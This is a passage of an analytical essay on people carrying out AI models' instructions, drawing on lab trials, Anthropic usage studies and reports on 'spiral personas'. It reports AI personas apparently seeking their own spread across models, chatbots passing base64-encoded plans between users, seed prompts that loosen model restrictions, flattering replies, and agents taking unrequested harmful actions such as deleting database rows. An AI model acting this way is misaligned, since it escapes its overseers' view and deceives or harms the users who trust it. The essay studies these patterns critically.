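*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) drew partly on focus groups with software engineering students. One student described asking an AI for help with unfamiliar parts of a project. The AI "started changing a ton of things at once", and the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. Some participants stopped evaluating what the AI produced and then relied on it even more. The study can't show how common this experience is, but it identifies a practical problem that short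 puzzles leave out. By the time a user wants to start checking the AI's work again, there may be too much of it to review.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the experiments so far, a person could follow a model perfectly by clicking a button or typing a number, but many instructions also take skill to carry out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models would help beginners do laboratory work that could, if misused, contribute to making a dangerous virus. The tasks used safer materials.

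The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received a goal for each of five tasks, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need, but they weren't given a method. They could try each task as often as they liked.

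The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) did so. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

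They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it, although the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they helped. People with models reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than people without them. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

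These novices were far from the perfectly compliant executor in the equivalence argument. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, so the models often had to rely on a beginner's description of what she saw. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text.

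The models also gave bad advice, often recommending the wrong materials on one task. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct supplies at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. That would explain why a model can do well on written questions from experts and still give limited help to a beginner. The trial can't show how much bad advice, bad questions and clumsy work each contributed to the failures.

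Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to the models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. This fits what Jones and colleagues found about feedback, since participants whose cells die get feedback that is hard to dispute.

A novice's mistakes may prevent harm, which matters in biosecurity, but they are a poor substitute for a decision to refuse. If a plan has 20 steps and a novice gets each one right 90% of the time without a second try, she will complete the whole plan about 12% of the time, whether or not anyone ought to carry it out. Her failures also become rarer as she practises or as the instructions improve. The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate what the most capable systems could do in the worst case.

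### Scientists carrying out GPT-5's proposals

At 99% per step, the same 20-step plan would succeed about 82% of the time. A few months after the novices finished, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) described an experiment with people who were much closer to that level of reliability. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA.

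People chose the goal, the starting procedure and some limits on what the model could propose. After that, GPT-5 chose each next step:

1. GPT-5 proposed a batch of eight to ten variations on one part of the procedure.
2. Scientists carried them out, postponing any that needed supplies they didn't have.
3. They measured how well each variation worked and uploaded the data.
4. The best results went into the next prompt, which otherwise followed a fixed form, and GPT-5 proposed another batch.

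There were five rounds and 44 variations. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave the model no other advice. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise described the model suggesting improvements and people carrying them out and reporting back. On the four questions, the scientists understood the work and could have refused it, but they had agreed to leave the content to GPT-5.

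The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. Most of that gain came from a part of the procedure for which GPT-5 made 13 suggestions in a single round and did not revise them after seeing results. The scientists picked the suggestion that worked best, and that part improved 36-fold. The part that GPT-5 refined over five rounds improved 2.6-fold. The experiment shows that a model's suggestions can be very useful to people who can test them, but it is weaker evidence that passing results back and forth made them useful.

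The scientists measured each variation only once during the search. When they retested the eight most promising ones from the five rounds, many showed smaller effects. The reported gains come from three further repetitions of the best candidates, so they are more reliable than the early results. OpenAI, which was reporting on its own model, says the gains are specific to this setup and doesn't expect the new method to replace the standard one for most purposes.

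The scientists gave the model much better information than the novices did. They knew how to do the work, so when one of GPT-5's variations did badly, the most likely explanation was that it was a bad idea. When a novice's attempt failed, it was hard for her or the model to determine whether the instructions were wrong or she had made a mistake in following them. If she reports only that "it didn't work", the model may abandon a good plan or keep trying to fix a bad one.

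The difference should not be attributed to skill alone. The novices had to complete several unfamiliar tasks from scratch, while the scientists made small changes to a procedure that already worked. The novices also used a mixture of models, and had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. A fair comparison would give both groups the same written proposals and count how many each group carried out correctly.

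When a user relays a model's instructions, the process is more like an agent loop if the user is skilled, because skilled people carry out the instructions accurately and return accurate results. They are also best able to spot a dangerous instruction. The GPT-5 experiment couldn't test whether they would, because its 44 proposals didn't include a deliberately bad one like the one Anthropic had given its testers.

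OpenAI and its partners also tried replacing the scientists with a robot they built to carry out procedures written in plain English. They gave it the best variation from the first round. That variation improved results 2.13-fold over the standard method with the robot, compared with 2.39-fold with the scientists. The robot's absolute yield was only about a tenth of the scientists', but its results would have led the model to much the same conclusion about which method was better. The study's main precautions, a harmless test system and a narrow task, applied equally to the robot and the scientists.

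## What usage records show about relaying

The people in these experiments knew that someone was studying them, and most were doing tasks that a researcher had chosen. AI companies hold records of people using chatbots for purposes they chose themselves, and Anthropic has published several analyses of its records. A model reads the conversations and sorts them into categories, and Anthropic's researchers generally see only totals and summaries that each cover many people. This protects users' privacy, but nearly every figure therefore depends on how a model classified the conversations.

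Outsiders have had little chance to study AI companies' usage records. Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers. The teams chose their own questions, but Anthropic ran the analyses itself, after its legal and privacy staff had reviewed them, and excluded business customers.

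### Pasting errors back

In February 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which he told a model what he wanted and pasted in any error messages without comment. The photograph owner did the same with `ModuleNotFoundError`. She couldn't understand the message, whereas Karpathy could have understood his but found that he usually didn't need to read them.

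Two months later Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding interactions from a single week on its chatbot, Claude.ai, and its coding agent, Claude Code. A model sorted each conversation into one of five patterns. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and says little more. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user checks the results, for example by sending back any errors. Anthropic counts both as automation. The other three patterns, which it calls augmentation, are working on something together, learning about it, and having Claude check the user's own work.

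Feedback loops made up 21.3% of coding conversations on Claude.ai and 35.8% of those on Claude Code. The higher figure for Claude Code seems odd, because a coding agent can return many errors to the model without the user's help. Anthropic says that these conversations still need a person's input, "even if that input is simply pasting error messages back to Claude". But its short definition of the pattern, "task completion guided by environmental feedback", also covers failed tests that the software passes on by itself, so some of the 35.8% may be sessions in which nobody relayed anything.

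Anthropic also compared software conversations on Claude.ai with all other conversations there. Feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software conversations, which would put them at about 3% elsewhere. A likely reason is that a computer reports many coding mistakes within seconds. Someone who asks for a cover letter has nothing comparable to paste back, and may hear from the employer weeks later or never. The 3% could also leave out people like the woman with the failing Wi-Fi. "Did that, still dropping" returns a result to the model, but a long conversation like hers might look more like learning about routers than a feedback loop.

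Later reports in the series cover all Claude.ai conversations and not just coding. Anthropic (2026) gives figures for automated and directive conversations, and subtracting the second from the first leaves the feedback loops:

| Month | Automated | Directive | Feedback loops, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 13% |

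Rounding could shift each result by a point, so the table shows no clear trend. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose only slightly in February 2026, from 52% to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The 13% can't be compared directly with the 21.3%, which covers only coding. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations. If feedback loops had still accounted for 21.3% of those and 3% of the rest, the overall share would have been about 9%, lower than the actual 13%. There is therefore no sign that people using the chatbot had stopped returning results, although the way conversations were classified may have changed between reports.

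The feedback-loop label also covers more than relaying. In a later report, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. That user is giving her own opinion of the result rather than pasting an error she hasn't read. None of the five patterns identifies model-written prompts pasted into a new session, because the text is labelled as the user's. The feedback-loop share is therefore a rough guide to only one kind of relaying, and it could be too high or too low.

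### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines more directly who decided what, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions concerned matters such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

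On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If the photograph owner used a coding agent, she might decide to sort her pictures by year and leave the videos alone, while Claude would decide to install Pillow and choose how to read each file's date. By this measure she would still be in charge of the project, even though she wrote none of the commands.

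However, the averages give every decision equal weight. Choosing whether the program moves each photograph or copies it and deletes the original may be the only decision in the session that could lose a picture, even though it sounds like a detail of execution. The 70% also depends on whether the model attributes a plan to the user when Claude proposed it and the user accepted it by typing "yes". If it does, the 70% includes some planning that the user only approved.

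Anthropic checked some of its classifications against records that the software keeps automatically. These records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the model can tell what kind of work took place. It is weaker evidence that the model can tell whose idea something was, which is harder to judge and which no automatic record would show.

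A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. If each action takes roughly one call, the user initiates about one call in ten and the software initiates the rest. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

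Anthropic found that the users who let Claude do the most were also the most able to judge its work. A model rated each user's expertise at the task based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. An accountant who has never written Python can be an expert in this sense if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices when it breaks one.

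Sessions with expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic's strictest measure of success required firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Part of that gap may come from how expertise was rated. If Claude keeps correcting someone, the model will rate her expertise lower, and the session is probably going badly too.

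The records also show how often users stop, the protection that doesn't depend on their judgement. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. So people who don't understand what is happening do sometimes stop. But those sessions were visibly failing, so they provide little evidence about what users do when mistakes aren't visible.

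### Approving plans and approving steps

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This difference fits the division of decisions in the session study. People may be judging the plans themselves and leaving the steps to the model.

That would be a sensible use of limited attention, because a plan comes in ordinary English, before any work has started, and a user sees far fewer plans than prompts. Although the photograph owner can't assess `python3 -m pip install Pillow`, she can assess a plan to "copy the photographs into folders by year, then delete the originals", and she may well object to the deletion.

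Users may also reject plans more often than commands for more ordinary reasons. A plan is a model's first guess at what someone wants, so it will often need changing, whereas most single commands are probably fine. A user who only wants different folder names still has to send the plan back, and that may count as a rejection. Sending back a plan is also less disruptive, because refusing a command interrupts work that is already under way. And people who want to see a plan first have probably decided to read it, so they may be more careful than the average user.

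An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could add a harmful step to some plans, as Anthropic did with single commands in its study of 1,053 testers, and count how many reviewers objected to that step in particular. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would send back 39% of the dangerous ones, well above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers refused. But if she rejected a plan because of its folder names, the revised version could contain the same dangerous step, and she might approve it because the names had been fixed.

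Some dangers don't appear in a plan. Tom, who deleted his sister's pictures, would have approved a plan to "free up space on the family drive", and so would his sister. The harm came from the choice of folder, which might be made only after a plan is approved. Reading plans carefully and approving every command protects a user well from projects she doesn't want, but does little to stop a project she wants from being carried out badly.

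### Permission given in advance

The 97% figure leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. Claude Code lets people write standing rules that allow certain commands to run without asking the user. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

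An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that runs whatever code it receives. Suppose the photograph owner tires of approving her sorting program and allows every command that begins with `python3`. The agent could then run this without asking her:

`python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('Photos')"`

It deletes the Photos folder just as `rm -r` would. She meant to approve one program, but Anthropic points out that rules like this in practice allow everything. While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest rules so that its classifier still checks the commands.

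Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Like Tom, these users have in effect agreed to commands the model hasn't written yet.

The effect of standing rules on the 97% approval rate is unclear. They remove many routine prompts, so the remaining prompts should be more unusual and warrant more refusals, which would make the approval rate more worrying. But users without such rules still see all the routine prompts, and these users may account for most of the prompts counted.

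People seem to delegate more as they gain experience with Claude Code. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising an earlier Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that the figure passed 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They may have stopped checking each action beforehand and started watching the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. This lets them correct a model that has misunderstood the task, but it doesn't stop the model from deleting a file before they notice.

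Experience appears to have a different effect in the chatbot. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work through it with Claude over several exchanges. In both settings, experienced users may be putting their effort into directing the work. But neither comparison follows the same people over time, and people who found Claude disappointing had presumably stopped using it before they could count as experienced.

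Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

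This is better evidence about ordinary work than an experiment with paid testers, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions of each type. If it flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged auto mode sessions even if it were equally common in both modes. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

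### When software returns the errors

A coding agent would pass the photograph owner's `ModuleNotFoundError` back to the model without her help. If she had approved its commands in advance, the next thing she saw might be a message that her photographs were in order.

Returned errors help the model. Anthropic notes that users who break a large task into smaller steps create a feedback loop that lets Claude correct course, and gives this as one reason Claude may handle longer tasks in real use than in standard tests. The model can still correct course when software returns the errors, but the user no longer has a pause in which she might have become suspicious.

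According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing something broken fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent operating software, which includes installing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

The share of sessions spent on fixing things may well have fallen partly because agents now fix their own mistakes before anyone has to start a session about them. The models may also have made fewer mistakes, or new users may have brought other kinds of work. Each session counts under a single heading, so an hour of fixing errors while building something new would probably count as building. Even with a smaller share, the number of sessions spent on fixing things rose if total use grew by more than about 74% over the period.

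Anthropic compared conversations that produced a blog post or article across its products. In chat and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session contained a single prompt from a person. Anthropic says the requests were similar, so the difference lies mainly in how people work with each product.

The number of messages shows how many chances a user had to redirect the work, but not whether she used them. Twelve further messages about a blog post might contain many judgements about tone and argument, or just "go on" and "yes". The person with one prompt may have written a page of careful instructions.

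Those chances are becoming rarer outside programming too. In an October 2026 update to its August announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. People will probably keep relaying by hand longest where software can't reach the thing that needs changing, such as a router that has to be reset with a button, or where another person has to act next.

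### Messages written for someone else to send

Suppose a man asks Claude how to answer a text from a woman he met last week. Claude writes a reply and tells him to wait three hours before sending it. He waits, sends it word for word, pastes her answer into the chat and asks what to say next. Like the photograph owner's laptop, the woman receives the model's output and produces the text that goes back to it.

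Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found conversations much like this among 1.5 million from one week of Claude.ai use in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. They were looking for conversations that might lead a person to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really her own, or to actions that conflicted with her values. They call the last risk "action distortion potential" and say it arises when a user largely delegates actions that involve her values.

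Their method had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential.
3. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying that she regretted taking the advice.
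4. Software grouped similar conversations, and a model wrote a summary of each group. The phrases quoted in these summaries illustrate what users said and are not their exact words.

The scale measures something narrower than relaying. It rates help with technical or low-stakes tasks as "none", so the photograph owner would get that rating even if she ran every command without reading it. The rating is "moderate" when a user regularly delegates significant decisions, and "severe" when she delegates many decisions and actions across different parts of her life. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat deference as harmful in itself. If the man wanted to say exactly what Claude wrote but couldn't find the words, sending it did him no harm by their definition.

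Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with those of human raters, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating passes whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The screening step also dropped a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe action distortion potential. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations where this potential was moderate or severe, which is about 0.9% of the sample if those were all the cases in it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

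In the most common form of action distortion potential, the model supplied a complete script. One summary describes users who asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on timing, such as waiting three or four hours. The users accepted the text with little or no change and immediately returned for the next instruction. Another summary describes the same habit with job applications, legal documents and breakup messages. Users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this", and some said they couldn't think for themselves.

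The man with the text message does better than the photograph owner on one of the four questions, because he understands every word he sends. He can also refuse without leaving a job unfinished. But he has given up some control over timing, the one thing she kept throughout. Claude decides when his message goes out, and he doesn't call on Claude again until the woman answers. His case suggests that failing to understand what a model has written isn't the only reason people relay it, since he could judge the message himself but asked Claude to do it.

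The records contain only the chats, so Sharma and colleagues say that users "appear to" follow the scripts. A man who types "perfect, I'll send this" may rewrite half of it on his phone or lose his nerve and not send it, while another may send the text word for word and never mention it. If he pastes in replies from the woman he is messaging, they are better evidence that he sent something, but they don't show how closely it matched the script.

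### Regret and ratings

The larger model found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. One group of around 50 people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and then regretted it. The summary gives their reactions as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the sender.

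Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.018% as a likely lower bound, because it includes only people who came back to the same conversation and said what had gone wrong. That seems right for regret in general, but some of the regret they found may have been more about the outcome than about who wrote the message. People also regret texts they wrote themselves, especially after a rejection, and someone who has just been blocked has an obvious reason to blame the chatbot. "It wasn't me" is stronger evidence that authorship mattered, because it concerns whose message it was as well as how it was received.

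Users tended to like these conversations at the time. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users give that rating when the script appears, usually before anyone has replied to it. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Different people may have been leaving ratings by the end, or users may have come to trust AI more.

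The ratings matter because developers use human preferences in training. Often they train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores to reward the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues used purpose-written prompts to test one such model, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Training a chatbot on such scores could therefore make it more likely to give users complete scripts, even if nobody intended it. Developers now use other kinds of training data as well, so the size of this effect is unknown.

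Signs of actual harm were more common when users depended heavily on the chatbot or were in distress, but they were most strongly associated with emotional attachment to it and with treating it as an authority. In some of these conversations, users asked the chatbot for permission before making routine decisions, using phrases such as "may I".

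## Case reports of people who acted on a model's behalf

At least one person gave a chatbot that kind of authority on purpose, in public, and partly for fun. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 to spend. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces the prompt. Fall offered to be "a liaison between you and the physical world" and promised, "I will do everything you say". The model's only goal was to make as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without breaking the law or requiring manual labour.

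### HustleGPT

The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* and The Decoder describe what followed on the first day:

1. GPT-4 proposed a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commission on sales by other companies.
2. It found a cheap web address, which Fall bought for $8.16. Hosting cost another $29.
3. It wrote a prompt for a logo, to be used with the image generator DALL-E 2. Fall reworked the result in a drawing program.
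4. It designed the site and wrote a first article about real products.
5. It told him to spend $40 of the remaining $62.84 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

Fall posted his progress on Twitter, and readers started offering him money. He said that he ended the first day with more than $1,300, thanks to investors and advertising on his Twitter account, and that the business was worth $25,000. After four days, he put the total investment at about $7,800. He said the site had made $130 by 22 March.

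GPT-4 then suggested hiring a writer who would use ChatGPT, and launching subscription software. Fall had promised daily updates for 30 days, but on 12 April, shortly before the 30 days were up, he announced that HustleGPT would take second place to his other work. The site still had one article, some placeholder text and nothing to buy. Some of his followers accused him of conning them.

Investors had put in about 60 times what the site earned, and they were probably not paying for a page about green gadgets. Fall had fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers a few weeks before the experiment and more than 96,000 four days into it. This audience was the valuable part of the business, and it was drawn by the story of a man obeying a chatbot. A fair test of GPT-4's plan would have required someone to carry it out without publicizing the experiment.

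Fall does much better on the four questions than his promise suggests. He chose when to make each call and when to stop. GPT-4 wrote the plan, but he wrote the goal, the legal limit and the reports of what had happened. He could refuse, and he departed from the model's output on the first day by changing the logo. He understood what he was doing, since designing brands was his job. He also made what were probably the two most important decisions, whether to publicise the experiment and whether to accept strangers' money.

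### People who post for a persona

Fall invented his own role, but *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who seemed to have received theirs from a chatbot. A persona is a stable character that a model plays, with its own name, style and stated interests. The personas Adele Lopez studied claimed to be self-aware and constantly brought up spirals, so she called them "spiral personas".

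Lopez searched through hundreds of accounts, and possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand in case an AI model sabotaged the work. She recorded 115 cases and guessed, with little confidence, that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all. She found almost none from before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the beginning of April. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, usually with GPT-4o, and she suspects that an update to that model on 27 March caused the increase.

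Her account follows a typical user through 2025:

| Month | Stage | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Awakening | Reported that the chatbot had "awakened", sometimes after pasting in a prompt found online |
| May | Dyad | Introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement it had written, and signed later posts jointly with it |
| June | Project | Worked on something for the persona, such as a manifesto, a forum or a campaign for AI rights |
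| July | Spiral | Posted text written almost entirely by the model, including replies to other people's personas |
| August | Recovery | Often returned to earlier interests, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o |

Real cases were less orderly. Lopez says she arranged the stages partly for the sake of the narrative and that projects were spread over a longer period. She originally called the project "a very consistent development", but CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, her March 2026 update, reports one in only about 30% of cases. Many people still put a lot of work into projects, but they were not a normal stage.

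### Seeds and spores

Some of the projects consisted of writing prompts for other people to use. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a certain kind of persona in a new session. According to Lopez, most seeds are a paragraph or two long. They combine an attempt to loosen the model's usual restrictions with a description of the character, often in imitation programming code. A spore is a stored description of a particular persona, meant to let that persona reappear later or in another model. It works like a handoff summary, but describes a character instead of a task. People usually kept spores for their own use, though a few posted them widely.

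Lopez tried "a few" seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half produced the sort of persona she was looking for. She was the only judge, and she doesn't report trying ordinary mystical prompts for comparison. If "a few" means four, two successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 93%.

Readers ran informal trials and described them in the comments. One wrote a seed in the same style and reported that it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that Claude noticed something odd and wouldn't play the part if one line was missing. Another gave two models the output of a program that strings together New Age phrases, and both replied in a similar style. Scrambled extracts from two occult books had no such effect, but the mystical style appeared when this commenter pasted a model's analysis of the scrambled text into a new chat, without asking for a persona.

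The most detailed comment was from a user who came to accept that their state from April to late June closely resembled mania. They had been copying transcripts between several models, but whole transcripts used too many tokens. Eventually they had the idea of asking the AI to condense itself into a short "personality sigil", which they pasted in at the start of each new chat. Their reason was practical, like that of the blogger who asked Claude for a summary to save his quota. They said the sigil brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it.

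### Conversations between two chatbots

Some users passed messages between two chatbots. One person's chatbot wrote a comment, which that person posted on Reddit. A second person copied it into their own chatbot and posted the reply. The messages often began and ended with elaborate rows of symbols, which Lopez thinks were there partly to show each user which text to copy.

In one exchange between two users, the messages changed to base64, a standard encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols. It looks like gibberish, but anyone can decode it in seconds with a free tool. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against violence and a plan for spreading the personas. The plan set a posting schedule and asked recruits to paste a text into several AI systems. She presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were sending.

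If so, they understood less than the photograph owner, who could at least recognize an error message. But Lopez had no way to check, and the users may have decoded the messages or asked their chatbots to translate them. The text contained spelling mistakes and corrupted passages, which suggests that the models had encoded it directly, without using a program, but doesn't show what the users knew.

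Other messages consisted mostly of emojis and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one to several models without any context and asked what it meant. Their answers shared some themes, such as not confining thought, but differed widely in detail. Kimi K2's answer treated it partly as advice about taking notes. A code this vague would convey instructions poorly, though it might still help bring out a similar style in the next model.

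At least one person in this position was aware of it. CivAI quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", and added a laughing emoji.

### Four explanations for the spread

Lopez considers several interpretations and allows that more than one may be true. The personas might be something like friends who want company and continuity, parasites that harm their users, or enemies preparing for a later takeover. She thinks the most likely is a mostly accidental parasitism, in which human-like personas that mean no harm behave in ways that spread them and hurt people. But she takes seriously the possibility that some personas promote their own spread deliberately.

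Her main evidence for this is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes. Some were upset to find "their" insights on other people's accounts, which suggests that they hadn't copied one another. Personas also often suggested the move to another company's model. But one model talking to millions of people would probably repeat itself anyway, so the shared themes are good evidence that the ideas came from the model but much weaker evidence that it produced them in order to spread.

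The causal test for agents suggests a better experiment. Researchers could tell a persona that its chat will be kept permanently, or that nobody will see anything its user posts. If it asks for copies in order to survive, it should ask less often when copies are unnecessary or useless, and try something else when the user refuses. If it keeps asking the same way, the request is probably just part of the character. Several commenters thought the personas' methods were odd for something trying to spread. One pointed out that they hadn't told users to rent a server and run their own model. Another asked why models that can write software hadn't written a browser extension to pass the messages, which would have made the users unnecessary. But a persona that was trying to spread and wasn't very good at it might behave the same way.

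Selection could produce much the same result without any aim. Chatbots produce an enormous number of replies, and if a few of them include a request to be posted online, those are the ones strangers will see. A chain letter survives in a similar way, because it contains instructions to copy it, even if nobody remembers who wrote it or why. One commenter compared this to a tapeworm, which lays a great many eggs without intending to infect anyone.

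The best evidence for selection would be a family tree of seeds showing that later seeds inherited changes from earlier ones and that the versions people copied most became more common. Nobody seems to have traced one. Lopez noted a reason to doubt selection, which is that most users cared mainly about their own AI. Many of the forums also had only about ten subscribers, and most posts got one upvote or none, so seeds posted there probably didn't spread far.

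Another commenter suggested that a seed may contain very little information, and compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in a way they already could. On this view, each model already tends towards spiral personas and the seed only triggers them. Researchers could test this by giving several seeds to one model and one seed to several models. The persona should depend mostly on the model if the seed is only a trigger, and mostly on the seed if the text carries the character. The trial with New Age phrases fits the first possibility. The "personality sigil" that worked in four models fits the second, though its author was not a neutral judge of whether the four personas were the same.

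The third explanation is role-play. A language model continues the text it receives, and if that text is about a lonely machine that has just woken up, a plea to be remembered is a natural next line. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism and thought they were just mirroring their users. If role-play explains most cases, a persona's aims should change with the user's apparent wishes. Researchers could test this by giving models the same seed and having enthusiastic, bored and hostile users, or scripts that imitate them, continue the conversation.

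Asking the chatbot is less useful. CivAI's article quotes a post by a user who, after six months of belief, asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real. It replied that it had been trying to please them. Lopez suspects this confession was also an attempt to please, and she is probably right to distrust it, since by then the user plainly expected a confession.

If the personas were role-play, they would be less mysterious but not necessarily safer, because a model playing a character who wants to be copied will still output requests for copies, and a user may make them.

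None of these three explanations accounts for why anyone would agree. In the longest reply to Lopez's post, a commenter complained that the post described the strange texts in detail but hardly mentioned what the users believed. They compared this to describing Christianity as an unusual kind of writing that infects its hosts, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. On this account, someone who believes that a conscious being is in trouble and needs a message posted on Reddit will post it out of kindness. Their behaviour is not puzzling, although they may be mistaken about the facts.

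Lopez agreed that altruism was part of why users posted, but thought an inflated sense of importance mattered too, because many users felt that a new era was beginning and that they had a special place in it. If these beliefs drive the posts, people who stop believing should stop posting, even if their chatbot keeps generating requests to post, and people who never believed should ignore the requests from the start. Some users did stop and apologise when they changed their minds, which fits this explanation, but most of the evidence would have to come from people who were never persuaded.

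The role of sympathy also fits well with selection. Readers are kind, so they are more likely to pass on a text in which a machine claims to be suffering than a dull one. Another commenter observed that this would be so whether or not the claim was true. The best explanation of the records so far is that the model supplies the themes and often the request, and users act on it because of their own beliefs. This explanation doesn't need a persona with a goal of its own, but nobody has run the experiments that could rule one out.

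### The people Lopez couldn't count

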